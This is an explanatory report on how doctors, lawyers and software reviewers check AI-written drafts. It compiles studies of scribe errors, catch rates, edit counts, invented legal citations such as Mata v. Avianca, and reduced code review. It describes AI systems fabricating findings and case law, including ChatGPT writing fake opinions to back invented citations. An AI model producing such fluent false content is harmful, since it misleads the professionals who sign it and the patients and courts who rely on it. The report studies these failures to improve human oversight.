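# Checking AI-generated text when tired, rushed and solely responsible

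## What does checking an AI-written text involve?

Professionals in medicine, law, software and policing increasingly sign AI-written text. An AI system drafts a clinic note, letter, report or other document, and a person, the reviewer, approves it before anyone uses or files it. The reviewer should compare the draft with a source record, which is whatever the draft ought to agree with, such as the recorded conversation, the patient's chart or the cited judgment. Most research on this work comes from medicine.

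Suppose a doctor working alone on a night shift has to sign the discharge summary of a 71-year-old man whom the day team treated for pneumonia. He is about to go home, and the emergency department will send another patient up to his bed in ten minutes. Software drafted the two-page summary from four days of chart entries. The doctor has never met the man, and the colleagues who treated him are asleep. His family doctor will rely on the summary when deciding what to prescribe.

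Besides discharge summaries and letters, clinicians now handle AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and summaries of long charts. Ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, have some of the highest adoption rates in the United States, according to Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. UC Davis Health (2025), a hospital system in California, reported 350 scribe licences and more than 54,000 notes, with over 4,000 more each week. In a study of 8,581 outpatient clinicians at five large American academic systems, described by Pennic (2026) in *JAMA Study*, 1,809 had adopted a scribe (this is not a national rate). Clinicians who have a scribe do not use it for every patient. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial with 238 physicians, those with access to one product used it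 in 33.5% of visits, and those with the other in 29.5%.

The kind of draft determines where the reviewer has to look. A visit note condenses a conversation the reviewer took part in, often a few hours earlier. A discharge summary condenses days of entries by other people, and a chart summary may condense years of them.

### From draft to signature

Suppose the night doctor's draft contains the line "Continue metformin 500 mg twice daily for type 2 diabetes." Her first task is to pick out its four claims: the man has type 2 diabetes, he already takes metformin, the dose is 500 mg twice a day, and the team wants him to stay on it. Any of them can be wrong while the others are right.

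For each claim, she then has to find the source, or recall what happened if she was there. The time and effort this takes varies a great deal from claim to claim. She can check the dose against the medication list in seconds, but she may have to read several days of ward-round entries to learn whether the team meant to continue the drug.

Next, she compares the text with its source. Numbers and names must match exactly, but for most other statements she must decide whether two different wordings mean the same thing. One physician in Taylor's study found that the scribe had turned a conditional instruction about continuing a medicine into "take for one month". The short version is easy to read and looks like a fair summary until someone compares it with what the doctor said.

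She also has to judge which discrepancies matter, because she doesn't have time for all of them. The physicians in Taylor's study rated errors from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm). An electrocardiogram listed in the draft as an echocardiogram got a 2. A false statement that the patient had diabetes got a 4, as did an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain when aspirin had never been part of the plan. A false instruction to continue the current metformin dose got a 5.

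Then she must notice what is missing, which takes a separate and longer search. After that she corrects the text. She needs to know the right value, not just suspect that the draft is wrong, and the same mistake may recur further down the page. Finally she signs, and the draft becomes her account of the case, with whatever legal duties that carries.

She can do the last step without the others. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that guidelines called for doctors to review scribe notes by hand, but no rule required them to confirm in the software that they had done so.

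### What can be wrong with a draft

A fabrication is a statement that the source record does not support; researchers and vendors often call it a hallucination. In the night doctor's draft, it might be "no known drug allergies" when nobody had asked about allergies. A wrong value is a real item with the wrong number, name or date, such as 50 mg of a blood-pressure drug in the draft when the chart has 25 mg. A wrong inference connects true facts in a way that nobody had. For example, the chart records that the man felt dizzy and had started a new tablet, and the draft lists the tablet as the cause of the dizziness. Many studies also count wrong values and wrong inferences as fabrications, since the source record supports neither.

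An omission is an important fact in the source record that the draft leaves out. Say a scan on the second day showed a small nodule in the man's lung and the radiologist advised another scan in three months, but the draft mentions neither the nodule nor the advice.

The doctor could not learn about the nodule by rereading this draft, because the text is coherent and seems complete without it. Only the chart shows the error. Experience helps a little, because a doctor who knows what a pneumonia summary usually contains may notice that the antibiotic course is missing, but would have no reason to expect an incidental nodule. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in nursing at Columbia University, said in an article in The Hospitalist that omissions are harder to spot than fabrications because the surrounding note still reads coherently.

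To find omissions, a reviewer has to work from the source record to the draft and decide whether each item should be included. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), reviewers looked for fabrications by comparing 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes with the consultation transcripts. To find omissions, they compared nearly four times as many sentences (49,590) from the transcripts with the notes. They also had software that highlighted the closest matching sentences in the other document, which a doctor on a ward may well not have.

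Topaz pointed out that a scribe can only document what someone says aloud, so even the full transcript omits a physical finding that the clinician notices but does not mention. The clinician who examined the patient can add it from memory, but a colleague who signs later cannot.

### Measuring a review

Suppose the night doctor's draft has the four errors above: the invented allergy statement, the wrong dose, the wrong inference about the tablet and the missing nodule. She corrects the first two, so her catch rate, the share of errors she notices and corrects, is 50%. The other two are residual errors, which remain after review and go to the family doctor. If she also marks a correct potassium result as wrong, that is a false alarm. At best it wastes her time, and if she changes the result, it adds a new error.

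Suppose she had opened the medication list, seen 25 mg, and still left 50 mg in the draft because the draft looked reliable. This would be automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it.

The number of errors in the draft that survive review is the number it started with multiplied by the share that the reviewer misses. If a draft has four errors and the reviewer catches half, two survive, whereas if it has one error and the reviewer catches none, one survives. A more accurate draft can therefore result in a safer text even if people check it less well, so the catch rate alone is not enough to judge how safe a signed document is.

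### How often drafts are wrong before review

Asgari and colleagues made what they believe is the largest manual count of errors in AI-written clinical notes. They had a June 2023 version of GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of mock primary-care consultations, in 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows. Two doctors from a pool of 50 examined each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They found that 191 note sentences (1.47%) had no support in the transcript and that 1,712 transcript sentences (3.45%) held relevant information that the note left out. They classed 44% of the fabrications and 16.7% of the omissions as major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

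The percentages look small because a note averages about 29 sentences, but they amount to roughly 42 fabricated and 380 omitted sentences per hundred notes. Asgari and colleagues stress that a fabrication is more likely than an omission to cause harm, since a larger share of fabrications were major. But omissions were so much more common that they accounted for 286 major errors, compared with 84 for fabrications. A reviewer who looked only for invented statements would have missed more than three quarters of the major errors.

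One reason to be careful with these figures is that all the authors worked for Tortus AI, a scribe company, and took their baseline prompts from its product. Another is that the 1.47% is an average over good and bad set-ups. In one experiment, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, and this produced 54 fabrications in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the total. Another experiment used the same model with a different prompt and format and produced 3. The error rate therefore doesn't depend only on the model's age, and two products that use the same model may have very different error rates.

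Taylor's figures come from real clinics at UC Davis Health, where 31 physicians tried an AI scribe in July and August 2024. UC Davis Health's *AI notetaking pilot successful, program opens to next physician group* (2024) identifies the scribe as Abridge. The physicians produced 7,545 notes with it and rated 356 of them. They reported omissions in 18% of the rated notes and fabrications in 11.5%. In 9.3%, they found material that someone had said during the visit but that did not belong in the note or was attached to the wrong person, such as a spouse's anxiety medication in the patient's list. They had no concerns about 68% of the notes, while 5.3% contained at least one serious error, meaning one rated 4 or 5. If that rate held at UC Davis Health's later volume of 4,000 notes a week, about 200 notes a week would contain a serious error before review.

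The 94.7% is probably somewhat too favourable. The physicians volunteered for the pilot, most of them rated fewer notes than the project team asked for, and each judged notes from their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards. Nobody went through the recordings line by line, so the results don't include errors that the physicians overlooked. This may partly explain why Taylor's physicians reported far fewer omissions than the doctors in Asgari's study, who had the transcript and went through every sentence.

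Human notes also contain errors, and the evidence on how they compare with AI-written notes is mixed. When Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcript, those notes had slightly more fabrications but fewer omissions than the AI-written ones. In a study by Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration, published in April 2026, human notes scored higher than AI-written ones for all five simulated primary-care visits. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

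The gap between human and AI scribe notes depended heavily on the recording. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) gives average scores, out of 50, of 43.8 for humans and 20.3 for the scribes in a back-pain visit with background noise, 42.2 and 34.8 in a chest-pain visit, and 38.4 and 32.8 in a heart-failure visit. NEJM Clinician notes that two of the visits had accented speech and that the speakers wore masks in another. Across all cases, the scribes trailed humans most on thoroughness, by 1.23 points on a five-point scale (HealthDay, 2026), which fits the other evidence that omissions are the more common fault.

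These scores measure a note's overall quality, including its organisation and brevity, and cannot be converted into a number of errors. The human note-takers also worked from recordings, with no patients waiting. Contract terms prevented the researchers from interpreting the results for individual vendors, so a hospital cannot use them to choose a product. According to The Hospitalist, an earlier study of five scribes, led by the informatics physician Taylor Anderson, found an average of three errors per case with the potential for moderate to severe harm.

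Before Ontario approved 20 AI scribe vendors, its procurement agency sent each of them the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. Nine of the 20 scribes fabricated content, such as a referral for therapy or the finding "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. Accuracy made up only 4% of the total score, so a vendor could do badly on it and still win approval.

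But these figures count vendors, so "twelve of 20" does not mean that 60% of notes contain a wrong drug. With only two recordings, a single indistinct drug name could have caused most of the vendors to make a mistake. On the other hand, the vendors produced their notes offline, and the Auditor General warned that they could have run the recordings several times or altered the output, which would have made their products look better than they were.

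The Ontario tests are also getting old. A consultant quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) objected that they took place "several years ago" and that better systems have appeared since. "Several years" looks like an overstatement, as the approved list took effect in April 2025, and the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) relays the view that the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025. But the general objection is fair and applies to most of the evidence. Asgari's model dates from 2023 and Taylor's notes from 2024, and none of these three sets of figures covers a system from the past year. Newer scribes may well make fewer errors, but a hospital cannot work out how many fewer from the older figures.

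Readers can't rank these studies by their headline percentages, because the percentages are shares of different things. Asgari's fabrication rate is a share of note sentences, and its omission rate is a share of transcript sentences. Taylor's rates are shares of notes, and Ontario's are shares of products. Asgari's 1.47% amounts to 42 fabricated sentences per hundred notes, which suggests more fabrication than the 11.5% Taylor's physicians reported, unless those sentences were concentrated in a few notes. Definitions and detection methods also vary. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published fabrication rates from 1.47% to 61.6%.

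All four of these sources concern notes of conversations, but the night doctor's discharge summary comes from a chart. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* is a closer match. It covers the notes an emergency department writes when it passes a patient to the ward. Its clinical raters gave the AI-written notes an average of 4.52 out of 5 for correctness and the physicians' notes 4.90. For patient safety, the averages were 4.06 and 4.50 respectively.

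## How many errors do clinicians catch in AI-written drafts?

Estimates of the share of errors that clinicians catch range from about one in six to four in five, depending on the kind of error, the reader and the task. There are only a few estimates because researchers have to know which errors were in the draft before anyone reviewed it. Some researchers plant the errors themselves, while others keep the original draft and compare it with the signed version and the source record.

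### Planted errors in replies to patients

Biro and colleagues took the first approach in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington worked through 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written reply that they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the replies contained significant errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists. One had a typo in a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

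PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 physicians missed, on average, about two thirds of the faulty AI-written drafts. At least 13 of them missed each of the four errors, and only five noticed the problem with the ketoacidosis reply. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty replies unedited. One physician corrected all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one.

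In a survey after the task, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. Only one physician had sent no errors, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had just sent at least one that contained an error.

For the two medical emergencies, the warning signs were probably in the patient's message, a few lines from the draft, so a long search through a chart is unlikely to explain these results. A physician who read the message and worked out her own answer before looking at the draft would have had a good chance of catching both.

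But the study is small and includes only four errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, point out that the physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as factual errors. Omissions ought to be much harder to spot, but the comparison depends on one or two drafts of each kind. More than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, which is several times the rate of serious errors that Taylor's physicians reported in real notes. If people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, the catch rate in a clinic could be even lower than one third.

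### Fabrications in medical information

Junior clinicians did worse in a study published in the same journal in September 2026. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that they detected only 15.8% of the fabrications when evaluating medical information from OpenAI's GPT-4o in simulated encounters. Thirteen percent of them found none.

The clinicians in this study also did no better at catching errors when the clinical stakes were higher. This is discouraging, because a reviewer who is short of time can reasonably let small mistakes go as long as she catches the dangerous ones. One possible reason is that a reader can only give extra attention to a statement if something about it worries her, and a fluent false statement may not.

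The 15.8% may not apply to clinical notes, because a reader can check a discharge summary against the chart. That is tedious but doesn't require her to already know the answer, whereas checking general medical information means knowing the medicine or looking it up. Ashoo, an emergency physician, also cautions that results from junior clinicians don't generalise to experienced ones. GPT-4o is now an old model, and fabrications from newer ones could be easier or harder to notice.

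### Discharge documents in a real emergency department

Unlike these two studies, a trial in a paediatric emergency department involved real patients. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a preprint from a single hospital, reports that doctors in the trial caught most errors of one kind but few of another. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have a discharge document either assembled by staff from standard templates or drafted by an AI model running on the hospital's own computers and then reviewed by a clinician. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

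The study's main question was whether families understood the documents better, and they did not. The researchers also compared the drafts with the final versions and found that clinicians had edited 48 of the 58. The clinicians had removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added (82%), but had corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly (27%).

With only 22 errors of each kind, both percentages are rough. The 95% confidence intervals are about 61% to 93% for the additions and about 13% to 48% for the abbreviations. They don't overlap, so the difference is probably real. However, this calculation treats the errors as independent, and several may have come from the same draft or doctor.

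Doctors may catch one kind of error and not the other because the first is easier to notice and correct. If a draft mentions a rash that nobody saw or talked about, the doctor who examined the child an hour ago is likely to notice it because it conflicts with what she remembers. She can also delete it without looking anything up.

Now suppose she wrote "BS normal" after listening to the child's chest, meaning breath sounds, and the draft expands it to "bowel sounds normal". The phrase is common in discharge documents and agrees with her memory that the examination was normal, so nothing about it prompts her to check. She may even think it is what she meant by the shorthand. Yesil interprets the trial similarly, saying that doctors easily spot extra claims but skim past plausible expansions of medical jargon.

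Alternatively, the doctors may have noticed some of the wrong expansions and left them because they seemed harmless. Researchers can't tell from comparing a draft with its final version whether the reviewer overlooked an error or decided to ignore it. The trial's safety results fit this explanation to some extent, because none of the 117 final records for physicians contained a discrepancy that the researchers rated as seriously consequential.

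This is reassuring, but the trial was too small to rule out serious errors. If one in 50 signed documents had a serious error, a sample of 58 would still contain none about 31% of the time.

### Omissions, with the source at hand

Additions and abbreviations are both errors in the text, so the trial provides little evidence about facts that the text leaves out. The best figure for these omissions comes from Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026). In *CARE*, they describe a tool they built to flag possible errors in medical summaries. In their preliminary study of 75 clinician reviews, clinicians who had the source text beside the summary but did not use the tool found 50.4% of the omissions.

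Some of the omissions that reviewers "missed" may have been a matter of opinion. Two clinicians who independently marked the important facts missing from a set of summaries did not fully agree. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.85 for summaries of hospital stays and 0.72 for notes of clinic conversations. No reviewer can be expected to find every omission on a list that another careful clinician would have written differently. Still, the night doctor would probably not do better than those reviewers, since she has to find the lung nodule in four days of chart entries while another patient is on the way up.

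### Is the text better after review?

Researchers can also have experts score whole documents before and after review, instead of counting individual errors. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, with 17 physicians at an eye department in Kyoto. Eight of them reviewed AI-written discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated patients, and the other nine wrote the same documents from scratch. The experts scored the unedited AI drafts lowest for quality, and scored the reviewed drafts higher than the documents written from scratch in most respects.

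So review did improve these drafts. But the scores also cover style and conciseness, so they don't measure the share of errors caught. The department that ran the trial had co-developed the software, and the experts were among the study's authors, although they didn't know which documents were which.

Review can also remove useful material. In a Korean study of emergency discharge notes, six physicians edited AI drafts for 50 patient cases. The edited notes scored 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.34 for the unedited drafts, according to JUCM, an urgent-care journal. The difference is small, and the edited notes still scored higher than notes physicians wrote by hand (4.03). By the raters' standard, the physicians removed more relevant information than they added, though a physician who cuts a detail she considers unimportant may be right and the rater wrong.

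Reviewers can also introduce outright errors. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. Editing a draft directly took the doctors more effort but gave precise results. When they told the model what to change and let it rewrite the draft, the work was easier but the model introduced errors.

### Unedited drafts and edit counts

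A hospital can't easily repeat these studies to find out how carefully its own staff review drafts. Edit counts are much easier to get because scribe software can record them automatically.

In Taylor's pilot at UC Davis Health, physicians left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. In the median note, they changed 9% of the words. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Because of technical problems, the vendor could provide data for only these 960 of the pilot's 7,545 notes.

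Physicians may have checked the 14.9% of notes they left unedited, since a physician who reads a draft carefully and finds it correct makes no edits. The pilot's physicians had no concerns about 68% of the notes they rated, but they edited about 85% of the notes. This suggests that physicians make many of their edits for reasons other than fixing errors, although the comparison is loose because the two samples are different.

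The ear, nose and throat specialists in the pilot are a striking example. They edited more heavily than any other specialty with data, changing a median of 34.4% of the words in a note. Yet they gave a perfect score to all 26 of the notes they rated. They seem to have rewritten about a third of the text in drafts that, by their own account, had nothing wrong with them. (There were only three of these specialists, so this may be a matter of personal habit.)

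Clinicians edit AI drafts for style and local fit as well as accuracy. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, a qualitative analysis, found that clinicians often correct names, doses and test details. They also turn long paragraphs into bullet lists, move a patient's surgical history under its own heading and cut repetitive text. One of the main changes Sharma's ophthalmologists made was to adapt generic answers to local practice and their patients' expectations.

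The UC Davis measure makes this worse because it counts changed words regardless of their clinical importance. The vendor added up the words that a physician had inserted, replaced or deleted and divided the total by the length of the final note. In a 400-word note, correcting a dose from 50 mg to 25 mg might prevent an overdose but changes only one word, or 0.25% of the note. If the physician moves a 40-word paragraph further down the page, the software may count 40 deletions and 40 insertions, or 20%.

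An edited draft may also have been poorly checked, because people can easily improve the wording without asking whether it is true. In Biro's simulation, at least 65% of the physicians missed each error, but at most 45% sent the faulty reply unedited. So for each of the four errors, at least a fifth of the physicians edited the reply but left the error in. In the paediatric trial, clinicians edited most of the drafts, but 16 wrong expansions remained.

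Edit counts are more useful for following the same physician over time. Taylor suggests watching trends in heavily edited and unedited notes for early signs that physicians have become less vigilant. If a doctor goes from leaving 10% of her notes unedited to 60%, somebody should find out why, because the count alone doesn't show whether she has stopped reading the drafts or the software has improved.

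In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2026. Of the 126 people in the analysis, 56 used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week, nearly all of them with ChatGPT. These regular users said they checked an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before putting them in the record. Thirty-six of them (64.3%) had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's care.

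Clinicians probably check fewer than the reported 70% of outputs line by line, since people tend to overstate how conscientious they are and fewer than half of the invited staff returned the questionnaire. Even at 70%, nearly a third of drafts would enter the record without a line-by-line check. If errors are as common in those drafts as in the others, and a quicker read finds few of them, clinicians can't catch much more than 70% of errors overall, however good they are at spotting them when they do check.

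Users who trusted the tools more also checked less, with a modest correlation of −0.31. A survey at a single point in time can't show whether trust affects checking or checking affects trust. People who trust the software may see less need to check it, or people who check less may find fewer errors and so have less reason to distrust it.

### An illustration of residual error

Suppose, for illustration, that clinicians review 100 drafts, five of which contain one serious error each. They would sign four drafts with the error uncorrected if they caught 20% of the errors, and one if they caught 80%. Both rates are plausible given the studies above. The 20% rate is close to the result for junior clinicians and GPT-4o, and the 80% rate is close to the result for unsupported additions in the paediatric trial.

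At UC Davis Health's later volume of 4,000 notes a week, clinicians would miss 160 serious errors a week at the low catch rate and 40 at the high one. Without better checking, the software would have to make a quarter as many serious errors to bring 160 down to 40.

The clinicians would have trouble telling which group they belonged to. Those with the low catch rate find one serious error in 100 drafts, so the software seems to them to be right 99% of the time, while those with the high catch rate find four and think less of the same software. A reviewer's impression that the drafts are "nearly always fine" is therefore weak evidence that they are, especially if she checks quickly. This is one way the Romanian pattern of high trust and little checking could sustain itself.

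The example assumes that reviewers don't add errors and that all five errors are equally easy to find. The paediatric trial shows that the second assumption is unrealistic. If all five were plausible errors like the wrong expansions, the catch rate might be closer to 27%, even among doctors who remove nearly every unsupported statement.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

The paediatric trial has the best evidence that the type of error matters, since the same group of clinicians reviewed the same set of drafts and caught one type of error much more often than the other. The usual categories don't capture this difference well, because many studies would count both an invented rash and "bowel sounds normal" as fabrications. Whether the error conflicts with something the reader already knows seems to matter more.

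Errors in notes made by older dictation software may have been easier to notice. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed speech-recognition notes. A misheard word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense, which a reader can notice without opening the source record. Language models' errors are rarely this easy to notice, because their false sentences are as fluent as their true ones.

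Whether a reader catches an error also depends on her access to the source, and her own memory is the quickest source to check. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Two of the three produced notes of telephone calls that described a physical examination. In one call, the clinician had said aloud that an examination wasn't possible, but the note still recorded the patient's rash as an examination finding. The clinician who made that call could see at once that this was wrong, but a colleague reading the note later would have to know that the consultation took place by telephone.

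The night doctor has the chart but no memory of the patient. Her position is similar to that of the clinicians who found half the omissions in Bedi's study, and worse than that of emergency doctors who have just examined a child. But access to the source isn't enough. Biro's physicians probably had the patient's description of the symptoms, and most still missed the ketoacidosis.

It's less clear how much experience helps. Junior clinicians had the lowest catch rate in any of these studies, but they also had a different task from everyone else, so their inexperience may not be the reason. Biro's participants were practising physicians, and they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Knowing more medicine helps an experienced doctor recognise an implausible dose or diagnosis, but it doesn't help her recognise a plausible error about a patient she has never met.

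Simulations could bias the results in either direction. Participants may check less carefully than they would at work because no real patient can come to harm. But they may also check more carefully, because they know that researchers will look at what they did and they usually don't have a waiting room full of patients. *For the record* cites a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note in simulation. At that rate, editing would take a doctor who sees 20 patients a day an hour and a half. None of the studies here gave clinicians the same drafts both in simulation and at work, so they can't show which effect is larger.

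The catch rate also depends on what researchers count as an error. Fox's team reported at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 scribe notes they audited. To test how much this figure depended on their strictness, they had the same AI reviewer judge the same candidate errors twice. It confirmed 9.3% of them under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. Clinicians will probably appear to catch a larger share of errors if researchers count only clear and serious ones than if they count every debatable one. Planting errors avoids most of this problem, because researchers know in advance what is wrong with each draft. But they still have to choose which errors to plant. If Biro's team had planted four other errors, the physicians might have caught most of them or almost none.

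## Do lawyers, programmers and other professionals check better?

There is no good evidence that they do. Most research on lawyers, programmers and police officers who approve AI-written drafts doesn't measure what share of the errors they catch. In law, the evidence is mainly errors that a lawyer missed and somebody else then found. In software, it is mainly records of who approved which change and what happened to it afterwards.

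### Invented citations in court

A lawyer who argues a point of law cites earlier judgments that support it. If she asks a chatbot to find some, it may give her a case name, a court, a date and a quotation, all in the right format, for a judgment that doesn't exist. She puts the citation in her draft, and unless she or a colleague looks it up, it goes to the court under her signature.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by the French legal scholar Damien Charlotin, describes Mata v. Avianca, the New York case that became the landmark in 2023. Lawyers for a man suing an airline used ChatGPT for research, partly because their subscription gave them little access to federal judgments. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the man's lawyers defended them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT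 had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, less for the first mistake than for failing in their duty to ensure that the filing was accurate and then defending the false cases.

The lawyers could not use the copies to check the draft, because ChatGPT had produced both. They needed an independent record, such as the court's own files.

A better research subscription would have helped these lawyers, but they would still have needed to check the results. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that search real documents before they answer. *Handling Hallucinations* gives United States v. Farris, a 2026 federal appeals decision, as an example of the problem.

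### How many cases there are

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 after nearly eight weeks, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter.

Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully now that fines are higher, and the recent counts may rise as he finds more cases. The quarterly counts can't separate these explanations.

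With few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. The database therefore leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that the lawyer withdrew before any judge wrote about them. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

Many of the 2,334 cases also don't involve professional checking, because the filers were representing themselves. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis by LawDistrict, a commercial firm, which found that self-represented litigants accounted for 60% of the American cases. If the same share held worldwide, lawyers and other professionals would account for at most about 930 cases.

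The British figures are similar. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026), a barrister, provisionally attributes 64% of his 100 entries to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers or their firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. The entries include suspected and disputed cases as well as confirmed ones. Lee warns that these shares of his collection don't establish how often each group makes errors.

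Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". He may be right, but we can't tell from the database. To calculate a catch rate, researchers would need to know how many invented citations lawyers caught before filing, and nobody records that number.

### What courts expect of the lawyer

Courts treat checking as the lawyer's job, whatever tool she used. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes *LeTennier*, reportedly the first New York appellate decision on sanctions for misusing generative AI. The judges accepted that the technology can save costs and widen access to justice, but noted that when a party doesn't confirm the results, the opposing lawyers and the court may have to spend countless hours separating fact from fiction.

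Penalties vary widely. The federal district court in Oregon fined a lawyer $15,500 for citing fake cases and not being "adequately forthcoming, candid, or apologetic" about it, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* reports that in a bankruptcy dispute, the majority at the federal appeals court in Chicago only reminded the lawyer to take care, while Judge Hamilton, dissenting, found an "astonishing number" of wrong and hallucinated citations and wanted sanctions.

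Some courts have also begun to require citation checks in their rules. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 rule change in one American state that requires filings to include a statement verifying that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. Signing such a statement may remind a lawyer to check, but she can sign it without checking, just as a doctor can sign a note she hasn't read.

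### Do solo lawyers check less?

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (October 2025), Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn looked at which lawyers were getting caught. She took 114 American cases from Charlotin's database in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or probably caused. Some cases involved more than one firm, so she counted 129 firms and government offices. Of these, 65 (50.4%) were solo practices and 51 (39.5%) were firms with two to 25 lawyers. Only two incidents involved firms with more than 1,000 lawyers.

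Pfefferkorn's figures don't show whether lawyers without colleagues check less carefully, because she doesn't say how much of all litigation solo lawyers handle. Solo lawyers account for half of the incidents, which is what one would expect if they were as careful as other lawyers and made half of all the filings by lawyers in American courts. If they make only a quarter of those filings, a solo lawyer's filing would be about three times as likely as another lawyer's to end up in the sample. Pfefferkorn describes a profession "dominated by small and solo practices", which suggests that a good part of the 90% reflects how common such practices are.

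An invented citation gets into the database only if an opponent or a judge notices it, so the cases are not a random sample of errors. The chance of someone noticing probably varies with the size of the firms. In 56% of Pfefferkorn's cases the errors came from the plaintiff's side, and in 31% from the defendant's. A solo lawyer who sues a large company often faces a firm with staff who can look up every citation, but may not have time to find the same mistake in that firm's filings.

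Five careless lawyers, all from solo or small practices, account for 12 of the 114 cases. Four of them had two cases each, and one had four within 30 days. Pfefferkorn sometimes had to guess whether a lawyer worked alone.

If solo lawyers do file more invented citations, it may be because they use AI more often or use tools that invent more, rather than because they check poorly. Of the 34 cases that named a tool, 18 involved ChatGPT and six involved AI tools from Westlaw, a legal research service. Pfefferkorn also points to heavy caseloads and too little support. Her figures fit these explanations about as well as they fit the idea that people miss more errors when no colleague reads their drafts.

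### Twice as much code to review

Programmers had a system for checking one another's work long before AI. A developer proposes a change to a program by submitting a pull request. A colleague normally reviews it, and may comment or ask for corrections, before the change merges into the main version. If the change causes trouble later, the team can revert (undo) it. The system records each step, so researchers can see much more of the review process than they can in law or medicine.

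He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, used such records from a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests a month, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored. (He and colleagues' main estimate of the increase due to AI use itself is lower, at 1.46 times.)

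The company had also grown, so the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that AI software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

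The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for detailed review and to have quickly approved most of the extra work. However, as with unedited clinic notes, an approval without a comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that were merged stayed about the same, and the share that were reverts fell slightly. In the week or two after an AI-authored change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

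The merge rate is a poor measure of quality, since it will stay high if reviewers approve changes more readily. Reverts are better evidence, and they make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. But a team reverts a change only if someone notices a fault and decides that undoing the change is the best fix. The figures would not include a security hole that no attacker has found yet, or code that works today but that no one at the company understands well enough to repair. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

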